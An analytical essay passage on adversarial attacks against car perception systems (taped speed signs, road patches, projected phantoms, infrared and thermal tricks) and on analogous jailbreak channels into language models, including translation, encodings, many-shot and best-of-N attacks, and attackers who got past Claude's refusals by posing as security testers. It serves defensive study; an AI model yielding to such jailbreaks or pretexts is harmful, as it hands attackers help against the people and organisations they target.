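That came to 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. They took the reaction time of 2.5 seconds from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 to act. They made 80 scenarios from 40 recorded drives and used patches 24 to 36 metres long. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

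The comparison slightly overstates the danger of the attack. A car that reaches the lane line has not necessarily crashed, and the 2.5 seconds is a reaction time for braking. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel it pull and respond sooner. But that driver would have to react nearly three times as fast as the handbook's driver, and people who rely on automation are often slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

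The physical evidence is more limited than the simulated evidence, because nobody drove a car over a real patch. The researchers printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software output a left steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed the patch to produce. They then drove a Toyota Camry at 28 mph on a dead-end road and fed the false lane data directly into its software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs.

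The Camry's other safety functions did little to help. The lane-departure warning gave no alert because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering, a common-cause failure. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Toyota designs the braking to activate only when a crash is extremely likely, which avoids false alarms but leaves little time to respond to a sudden swerve.

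The researchers informed 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems. Ten replied and began investigations, according to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*. This was a better response than McAfee received, although starting an investigation doesn't guarantee a fix.

### Three replies that depend on circumstances

McAfee chose an alteration that made the camera read 85 but left 35 easy for a person to read, and many who saw the sign didn't notice the change. This weakens Mobileye's comparison with human drivers. People also consider where a sign is. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argues that even a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street would make nearly every driver suspicious. Mobileye didn't apply the human standard consistently, either. Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above* reports that the company again said there was no vulnerability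 when researchers showed that its camera accepted a street sign projected from a drone, which no human driver would have accepted.

The reply that a driver can take over is right about the tape. Gaining 50 mph takes several seconds, the display shows the false limit, and the researcher at the wheel slowed down safely. The reply is a weak answer to the dirty road patch, because a steering error becomes dangerous sooner than a wrong set speed and leaves the driver less time to react. It also doesn't apply to cars without a driver, which Mobileye conceded when it promised more redundancy for autonomous vehicles.

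In very limited tests, McAfee could not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera using the tape. The newest Teslas of the time were also safe, because they did not appear to read speed signs at all. But cars with the old cameras stayed on the road. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable, and the hardware differences made them hard to upgrade. By subtracting Mobileye's total sales in 2014 from its total in 2018, Stumpf calculated that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes may have had an EyeQ3, but nobody seems to have tried the tape on those that weren't Teslas.

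Language model developers who run the model on their own servers are better placed than car makers to fix a deployed system, because they can replace the model for every user at once. Once they have published the weights, they are worse placed, because they have no equivalent of a recall.

### When the camera and the map disagree

A road authority sets the speed limit, and putting tape on a sign doesn't change it, so a car with a record of the true limit can detect the alteration. The car uses satellite positioning to find its place on a digital map, looks up the stored limit for that stretch of road and compares it with what the camera read.

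Since 2024, new cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which shows the current limit and either warns a speeding driver or slows the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules. Its preamble describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, but manufacturers don't have to include a map, and one that only distinguishes urban from non-urban areas and marks the main motorways can be enough.

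According to the preamble, if the two sources disagree, a numerical speed sign "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information". This makes sense because roadworks and new limits appear on signs before they appear on maps, but a car following the principle would use the limit on an altered sign and ignore the record that could expose the alteration. The preamble does anticipate vandalised and manipulated signs, but it states that the driver remains responsible. The approval tests use only signs without significant damage, so passing them doesn't show that a system can handle a sign altered with tape.

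A car could instead adopt the lower of the two limits, which would defeat the 85 mph trick. An attacker could then use a false low limit to slow traffic on a motorway, though that is usually less dangerous than speeding through a town. A car could also keep its current speed and prompt the driver to decide, but drivers would then get many more prompts.

How many more depends on how often the sources are wrong without any attacker. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, measured this on three cars, and Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reported its findings in June 2026. To pass EU approval, a car must show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven. Thatcham also counted how often the car was right when the limit changed:

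| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS (worst) | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 (best) | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The measures differ because a long stretch at a steady limit adds many correct miles but no new decisions. Averaging over distance hides errors made where the limit changes, much as averaging over frames hid errors for stop signs. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 100 mph. Checking the readings against a list of legal limits would have caught those errors without a map.

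With errors this common, a disagreement between camera and map is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose they disagree at one speed-limit change in ten without any tampering, and an attacker has altered one sign in 10,000. The car would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. It could still respond cautiously to all of them, but it could not treat each one as an emergency. Sato and colleagues see the same difficulty in using detailed maps to check lane lines, since small positioning errors would make the map and camera disagree even when both are accurate.

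The speed limits stored in maps can be made more reliable. The European Transport Safety Council's *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information* describes a proposal to make EU member states publish the limits for their entire road networks, which would let map makers check their maps against data from the authorities that set the limits. This official data would be more independent of car cameras than a crowd-sourced map. If a map learns limits from passing cars' cameras, and those cameras all misread the same taped sign, the error may end up in the map.

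Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers must keep speed-limit detection reliable for 14 years after a car is built, but they have to supply free map updates for only seven. After that they may charge for updates, and some owners will presumably not buy them.

Under the EU rules, a falsely high limit mostly just suppresses a warning. The risk is greater when cruise control adopts the limit, and car makers now have an incentive to offer that feature. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), from the body that awards European safety ratings, gives 8 of its 20 speed-assistance points to cruise control that takes its set speed from the detected limit. When the limit rises, the car must start to speed up if traffic allows. The manufacturer may choose whether the driver has to confirm the change, so a car can earn full marks without even the double tap of a lever that was needed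 in the McAfee test. The protocol accepts a camera, a map or both as the source of the limit, but it now scores accuracy where the limit changes as well as over distance.

### What real attackers do

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an altered sign or a road patch to deceive a vehicle's perception software. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the Keen Lab report. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, told Beene it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try the tape before cars became truly autonomous. The absence of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that no attacks have happened, since a misread sign may look like ordinary speeding and an attacker can remove the tape afterward. But the absence is probably due more to a lack of motive than to poor detection. Someone who wants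 to cause a crash has simpler ways to do it, and a sticker gives him little control over whom it harms.

When people have had a reason to interfere with driverless cars, they have used cruder methods. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the same point about attackers generally in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which includes the phishing-detector case that NIST describes. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that the attacks academics study do apply in practice, but that research often assumes attackers have access to more information than they usually would.

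Language models have a very different record. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described an espionage campaign that used Claude against roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. These attackers gained something they wanted, could work from anywhere and could keep trying. Car makers could more or less safely wait for confirmed harm before improving their defences, but a language model developer that does the same will act too late.

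These attackers got past the refusals by posing as security testers. The spies said they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were doing defensive tests. The hacker in Mexico presented his work as a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Both claims were plausible because real security testers ask for much the same help.

### A record of who is asking

A request to find the weaknesses in a server can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who is asking and whether the server's owner has agreed. The model has only the text of the request, and an attacker can write anything in it. A second classifier given the same text may judge it better, but it has no additional facts. The developer needs a record that the user cannot change by typing, to serve the purpose that a map serves in a car.

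Verified access supplies one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, similarly lets individual users verify their identity and companies apply for their teams.

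These programmes reverse the European rule for speed signs, under which the sign in front of the camera overrides the stored record. A user who merely says he is a security researcher still gets the restricted service, because the programmes rely on the record instead. The difference is sensible, since a driver who ignores a temporary sign may hit a road worker, whereas a researcher who has to apply first usually loses only time. However, applying is harder for students and independent researchers, who may do honest work without an institution to vouch for them.

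The record is also less informative than a map, which stores the speed limit itself. Verification establishes who the user is, which is only a clue to what he intends. An approved employee can misuse the model, a thief can take over an approved account, and a state intelligence service can presumably set up a convincing company. Verification still makes lying riskier, because the developer knows whom to cut off or report, and an attacker who loses an approved identity can't replace it as easily as an email address.

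The application process also doesn't remove the need for defences against jailbreaks. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a universal jailbreak for Fable's safeguards could give an unverified user much of what the process is meant to control. A successful jailbreak therefore makes the record of approved users irrelevant, whereas tape on a speed sign leaves the car's map unchanged.

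For security testing, a developer could come closer to the independent check that a map gives a car by checking each job as well as each customer. Professional testers normally agree in writing which systems they may attack. If the owner of a system confirmed that permission directly to the developer, the model's tools could refuse to connect to anything outside the agreed list. The check would then cover the owner's consent, which makes the work lawful, and the wording of the prompt would matter much less. This would work only where the model acts on identifiable systems through tools the developer controls. A user who wants written instructions for a computer attack or a pathogen need not name a target.

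## Attacks with light and on the way a sensor forms its image

Light disappears as soon as the attacker switches it off, whereas tape on a sign stays there for a driver or the police to find. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used projectors and screens to show driver-assistance systems pictures of objects, which they called phantoms. They tested the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car, and two hardware generations of the Tesla Model X.

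A Tesla cruising at 18 mph braked to 14 mph as it approached a pedestrian projected on the road. In another test, the researchers played an advertisement on a 42-inch television, standing in for a digital billboard, and inserted a stop sign into one corner for half a second. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. It recognised every phantom sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Security Affairs' *Fooling self-driving cars by displaying virtual objects* gives a minimum of 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye, which a driver could easily miss.

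The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a picture because it has no depth. The car still braked, probably because a car that ignored its camera whenever its other sensors found nothing would sometimes hit a real pedestrian.

The researchers' proposed fix, GhostBusters, checks each road sign that the car's detector finds. Four small neural networks each judge one aspect:

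- whether the light coming from the sign is normal
- whether its surroundings are a likely place for a sign
- whether its surface looks real, rather than like bricks or leaves
- whether its apparent motion between frames fits the depth of a real scene

A fifth network combines the results. In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs, compared with 97.6% for a single network. When added to seven published sign detectors, it reduced the attack's average success rate from about 90% to below 1%.

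The researchers tuned the threshold to get zero false alarms, so that result needs some caution. Finding no errors in the 5,108 test images, real and fake together, is still consistent with a true error rate of about one in 1,700, which matters because cars pass many signs. All the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces, so the results may not hold for a billboard. GhostBusters also doesn't check pedestrians.

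Under eight white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system, the combined detector was on average more than 50 percentage points more accurate than the individual networks. An attacker chooses the pixels he projects but has much less control over how a wall distorts them or headlights wash them out.

### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car makers leave the filter out to improve detection at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) exploited the missing filter by shining an infrared laser on traffic signs. An unfiltered camera records a purple or orange blotch on a sign that looks ordinary to people.

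Earlier infrared attacks had to hit the camera of a moving car. Aiming at the sign is much easier because it stays still. A program searched for the best position, size and power of the spot, using only the sign classifier's confidence scores. In outdoor tests, the spot covered between 7% and 17% of the sign, and the classifiers misread at least 80% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

The test conditions were fairly easy for the attacker. The car drove at no more than 13 km/h, and the laser was 3 metres from the sign at night and 1.5 metres away by day, although the researchers also report success from 25 metres. They expect the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the laser is much more powerful. The success rate is an average over frames, so a car that tracks signs across frames might still recognise the sign correctly from those in which the attack failed.

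An infrared filter would stop the attack but would also remove the advantage at night. Sato and colleagues therefore proposed a detector based on speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light makes when it scatters off a rough surface. It caught 96% of attacks by day, with false alarms on 2.7% of normal signs, and 92% at night, with false alarms on 6.7%. The day and night tests each used only 75 attacked and 75 normal images.

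A year later, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, replaced the laser with an infrared torch shining through a patterned film, for less than $50. The earlier detector would probably miss this attack, because a torch doesn't produce laser speckle. They proposed a different detector, which achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, built a near-infrared display that an attacker can trigger remotely, and used it to fool sign classifiers from up to 20 metres away. They recommend infrared filters as well as a software detector.

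A good filter should stop the laser, the torch and the display, whatever pattern each one makes. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible-light prototype of their display, whose light would pass through a filter but would also be visible to people.

### Before the neural network gets the picture

Three lines of research from 2026 target steps that turn raw sensor readings into a picture or a distance, so the data may already be wrong when it reaches the neural network.

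Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one picture, with the short exposures preserving bright areas and the long ones preserving dark areas. This is temporal HDR (high dynamic range), and it assumes that the light stays steady in the meantime. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke the assumption with a pulsing light. If the light reaches the camera with strength E, the energy it adds to exposure b is:

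Q_b = E × (time for which the pulses overlap exposure b)

A steady light adds energy in proportion to each exposure's length, as the rest of the scene does. Pulsed light can fall mostly within one exposure and miss another, which gives the software contradictory versions of the same scene. The attacker doesn't need to synchronise the pulses exactly with the camera.

The effect varied widely across eight cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light. A Wyze security camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all 10 attack trials, and never under steady or randomly flashing light. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead. A camera without HDR was also disturbed, so the merging of exposures doesn't fully explain the effect.

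The only vehicle test used OpenPilot in a parked car, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's display showed a blocked path when the cone was visible, but no path at all under the pulsing light. Domeke and colleagues didn't observe what the driving software would have done. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight.

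The researchers' fix compares the exposures and discards one that doesn't fit. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and reduced the median error in brightness from 60.5% to 12.6%. But they corrupted only the long exposure, and they tested the fix in their own software rather than in a commercial camera. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per set of exposures, which is too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second, which has about 33. Sensors that capture all the exposures at the same time would leave the attacker much less to exploit, but a car maker would have to fit new hardware.

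Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, used a cheap reptile heater that reaches 240°C to exploit the way thermal cameras turn heat into shades of grey. Suppose a scene ranges from 20 to 40°C and the camera spreads those temperatures evenly from black to white. A person 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by half the scale. With the heater in view, the scale has to extend to 240°C, and the same person differs by less than 5%. Cameras normally use an uneven scale to avoid this, but when temperatures in a scene vary widely, they can behave almost as if the scale were even.

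From a car driving at 40 km/h, all three detectors missed the pedestrian every time with one of the cameras, and between 43% and 78% of the time with the most resistant camera. In some tests, the researchers used a setting on one camera that made the failure more likely, to imitate a scene with very mixed temperatures.

A second attack exploits the way thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes to correct for pixel drift. If a person-shaped heat source stays in view while a car waits at a traffic light, the camera can treat the extra heat as drift and start to correct for it, which leaves a human-shaped mark in the image after the car drives away. On a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h, the mark caused false pedestrian detections at least 91.8% of the time with the most vulnerable camera and 55.1% with the least vulnerable. The third attack uses reflections inside the lens, but it worked only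 within a couple of metres.

Adding an ordinary camera to a thermal one didn't solve the problem. Bhupathiraju and colleagues altered only the thermal images given to two models that use both cameras, and the models' average precision in finding pedestrians fell by 0.80 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey, warns that a false heat signal can determine the result when a system relies on its thermal camera in the dark.

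The three fixes change the signal processing. The first ignores sharp spikes of heat when setting the grey scale, which reduced the loss of precision from 50% to 4%. The second pauses the correction of any pixel whose offset has risen continuously for too long. The third finds very hot spots and darkens the part of the picture where their reflections would appear. It worked every time in the tests, but it may allow a new attack in which someone positions a heater so that the darkened area hides a real pedestrian.

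The attack on stereo cameras needs no special light. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and two cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels matches just as well, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

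The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The car behind perceived part of the vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no success rates. The team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and modified AI-based systems to respond to them differently.

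Researchers already knew that stereo matching could be attacked, although the university presents this as a previously overlooked weakness. *DoubleStar* (2022) did it with lens flare. Printing a simple repeated pattern is also not enough to make the attack work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with such a pattern, placed 7 metres away, produced an estimate of 7.1 metres.

### Closing a channel or checking for plausibility

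The threat model for stickers limits the attacker to colours that a printer can produce on the surface of a sign. Infrared light and heat are outside those limits, so testing a car against better and better stickers would never have revealed attacks that use them. The designers had made assumptions that hold on nearly all roads, such as that the camera records what people see or that the light stays steady for a few hundredths of a second, but nobody had listed these as things an attacker could change.

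An infrared filter closes a channel by blocking light by wavelength, so even an attacker who knows everything about the filter can't get much infrared light through it. GhostBusters and the speckle detector are plausibility checks, which look for side effects of an attack. They help only as long as the attacker can't avoid those side effects, and the move from laser to torch took about a year. Their practical advantage is that a manufacturer may be able to add them to existing cars through a software update. They are also the only option when the car needs the channel, as with a stereo camera, which has nothing but patterns to match.

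Several of these failures can also happen without an attacker. Flickering LED lamps disturb merged exposures, hot exhausts can leave marks on thermal images, and stripes occur on ordinary fences. Rampazzi makes this point about the stereo attack. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix these problems even if they think a roadside attacker with a projector is unlikely.

### Unexpected channels into a language model

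Language model developers made a similar omission. Early refusal training concentrated on short, typed English requests, although the models could also understand many other kinds of input.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into little-used languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of them when an attacker could try several such languages, compared with under 1% in English. One of the small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested mostly just translated such requests back into English, so a language helps an attacker only if the model is good at it.

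The same is true of encodings, which replace ordinary letters with other symbols. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) found that GPT-4 could be jailbroken with encoded requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand. So new channels open as models improve, whereas a car's camera doesn't become sensitive to new wavelengths after a software update. The paper concluded that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise the model will understand requests that the safeguard can't.

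Attackers gained a new channel when developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the attack worked better as they added examples. Long conversations can also cause failures without an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) retried requests with random variations and got past refusals in speech as well as in text and images.

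Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current models. The order in which developers work has probably changed less. They add a capability because users want it, then find out which of their safeguards don't cover it.

### Filters for strange text

The best-known attempt to filter inputs by their form was the perplexity filter of 2023. Automated attacks at the time added strings of apparent gibberish to a request. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

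perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum, over the n tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high, so a developer can reject any text above a threshold.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that the perplexity filter reliably caught gibberish attacks but also rejected roughly one in ten ordinary prompts, which can include pasted code, tables and typing errors. Gibberish was also a side effect of one method of attack, much as speckle was a side effect of using a laser. Within months, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had published *AutoDAN*, which generates jailbreaks in fluent prose that a perplexity filter lets through.

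Normalisation changes the input instead of rejecting it. Jain and colleagues had a second model paraphrase each prompt, which destroyed many of the gibberish strings but also worsened answers to ordinary requests. Paraphrasing does little against a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a false claim to be a security tester, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

Anil and colleagues tried classifying and modifying long prompts before the model read them. In one case this reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. They noted that a shorter input limit would prevent the attack entirely, but they preferred to keep long inputs available to users.

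### Whether image attacks carry over

Images looked like an especially dangerous channel for attacks, because the optimisation methods that work so poorly on text work much better on pixels. An attacker with white-box access to a model can adjust an image until the model stops refusing. A developer that keeps its weights private needs to know whether an image designed on a public model would also work on the developer's model.

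*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. The images jailbroke the models they were designed on, but almost never any others. Transfer partly succeeded between near-copies, such as two versions of one model from different points in its training. Transfer improved when the researchers designed an image on a group of models that all closely resembled the target.

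Later results suggest that whether an attack transfers between models depends on what the attacker wants. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, altered images so that models would misinterpret their contents, which is the same type of error as misreading a road sign. These attacks transferred to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Isha Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failed jailbreaks. Each model converts an image into its own internal representation, so there is no reason to expect an attack that manipulates this representation to work on a model that represents images differently.

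This is good news for developers of closed models, but it covers only one way of attacking with an image. A picture of a written request needs no optimisation and can work on any model that can read it. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) jailbroke six open models this way, with an average success rate of 82.5%. A developer who blurred or compressed every image to remove hidden patterns would still have to leave writing legible, because users upload screenshots and documents.

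### What it would cost to close a channel

At least one language-model channel can be blocked about as cleanly as a band of light. Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes "tag" characters that are invisible on most screens but readable by a model. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed in January 2024 that they could carry hidden instructions to ChatGPT. A developer can delete them before the model sees the text, and knowing about this doesn't help the attacker. Very little is lost, since their main legitimate use today is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Deleting every invisible character would do more harm, because Persian spelling needs one of them.

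The channels used for jailbreaks are harder to close because ordinary users need them too. Blocking little-used languages would exclude the people who speak them, and a short limit on inputs would rule out work on long documents or large programs. Developers can't block every encoding, because they can't list them all. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models newly invented codes within the conversation, and more capable models were more vulnerable. To block this attack, a developer would have to stop the model from learning new notation from its users, an ability that programmers and mathematicians need.

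Developers can instead narrow a channel. Transcribing speech before the model receives it removes sound patterns designed to manipulate the model directly, although an attacker may still be able to fool the transcriber. It also removes the speaker's tone of voice. Similarly, translating everything into English for a safeguard classifier would let the classifier work in the language it handles best, but would add some delay and any translation errors.

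Partial measures like these are useful because they push attackers towards methods that are easier to notice or refuse. An infrared filter pushes an attacker to use visible light, which people can notice. Closing unusual input channels to a language model pushes a jailbreaker towards plain requests in a major language, where refusal training is usually strongest.

How much usefulness a model loses when its inputs are restricted depends heavily on what it is for. A bank whose chatbot answers questions about accounts can refuse images and audio, limit messages to a few hundred words and accept only the languages its staff speak, and few customers will complain. The bank is like a car maker whose camera only has to work by day. The developer of a general-purpose model sells the ability to handle almost any input, so it will mostly have to rely on checks.

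## Fooling camera and LiDAR together: the limits of redundancy

A camera records colour and texture but has to estimate distance, while LiDAR measures distance directly but records little about an object's appearance. Radar measures distance and speed, and works better than either in bad weather. Most companies building driverless cars combine these sensors because together they are more accurate in ordinary driving. Researchers have also recommended sensor fusion as a defence against attacks, on the assumption that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once.

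In 2024 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, announced a system with 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. The Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai also fuse data from several sensors, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, which are cheap. Elon Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

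Mobileye, which competes with Waymo and Tesla, says the two companies chose differently because they had different priorities. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), Waymo aimed for a very low failure rate first and accepted expensive sensors and a limited service area. Tesla aimed for cheap cars that drive almost anywhere, with a person supervising and only five to ten hours between failures. The five-to-ten-hour figure comes from a rival and is nearly two years old.

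Musk's objection is partly valid. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian also had radar, but it acted on its camera data. A second type of sensor can reveal an error without showing which sensor is right. A car without one doesn't get that warning, and extra cameras are a poor substitute because one pattern can fool them all. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and filmed it with a multi-camera rig. On average, the pattern eliminated 51.18% of the detections made when the car had its normal paint. They had no access to the models they tested, although most of the detection models were closely related to the one they had used to design the pattern.

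### Multiplying failure rates

Three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, made the best-known case for redundancy in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted sensing mistakes to cause at most one accident in a billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would require recording over a billion hours, the equivalent of 3.3 million cars over a year. They proposed building three subsystems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

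Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability p. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems miss the same danger. If the misses were independent, any given pair would do so with probability p². To allow for some dependence, the researchers multiply this by a constant c. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to false alarms, which gives:

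P(miss or false alarm) ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1, the whole system still meets the target even if each subsystem fails once in about 77,000 hours. The researchers therefore concluded that about 100,000 test examples would be enough, instead of a billion.

They expect c to be small for physical reasons. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite problem. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas LiDAR tends to report objects that aren't there. Because these errors differ, the majority vote should catch them.

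Mobileye later simplified the design to two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and LiDAR. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company ran separate fleets of test cars to show that each could drive a car on its own. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) distinguishes this from ordinary fusion, in which all the sensors contribute to one model. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compared it to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. *True Redundancy* says each subsystem needs only tens of thousands of hours of test data, while a fused system needs hundreds of millions.

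When two subsystems disagree, there is no majority to settle it, so the designer has to choose which kind of error to reduce. Suppose each subsystem misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, misses fall to one in a million, but false alarms rise to nearly two in 1,000. Requiring both to agree before braking has the opposite effect. Mobileye reduces the problem by running each subsystem's model of the surroundings through formal safety rules. Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a sensing failure matters only if it would make the car break such a rule, so a falsely detected car two lanes away may do no harm.

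### Failures with a common cause

The multiplication works only if the subsystems fail for unrelated reasons. Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that would also disable its partner. For two components that each fail with probability p:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If p is 0.001 and β is 0, both components fail together once in a million times. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, so a modest amount of dependence makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors.

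The effect on testing is even greater. For P to be one in a billion with β at 0, each component can fail as often as once in about 32,000 hours, which fits Mobileye's estimate of tens of thousands of hours. With β at 0.1, each can fail only once in 100 million hours, which removes nearly all the reduction in testing that redundancy provided.

Separate development doesn't guarantee a low β. The classic evidence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Most failures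 still affected only one program, so a second program would usually have helped, though much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Neural networks may be worse in this respect. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derived a formula much like the beta factor's, with ρ as the correlation between two networks' errors:

P ≈ ρp + p²

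Researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks in a pair were trained on the same images, their errors had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. If each network rarely fails and the correlation is 0.6, adding the second network prevents only about 40% of failures. The networks also erred together most consistently on the images they were most confident about, so a car that trusted them whenever both were confident would miss those shared errors.

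These networks were simple and misclassified 9% to 34% of the images, so the figures don't describe a production car. Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing networks the same 3D digit from different directions. This lowered the correlation further, though not enough to justify the multiplication. Camera and LiDAR differ much more than two views of a digit, so the correlation in Mobileye's system may well be far lower.

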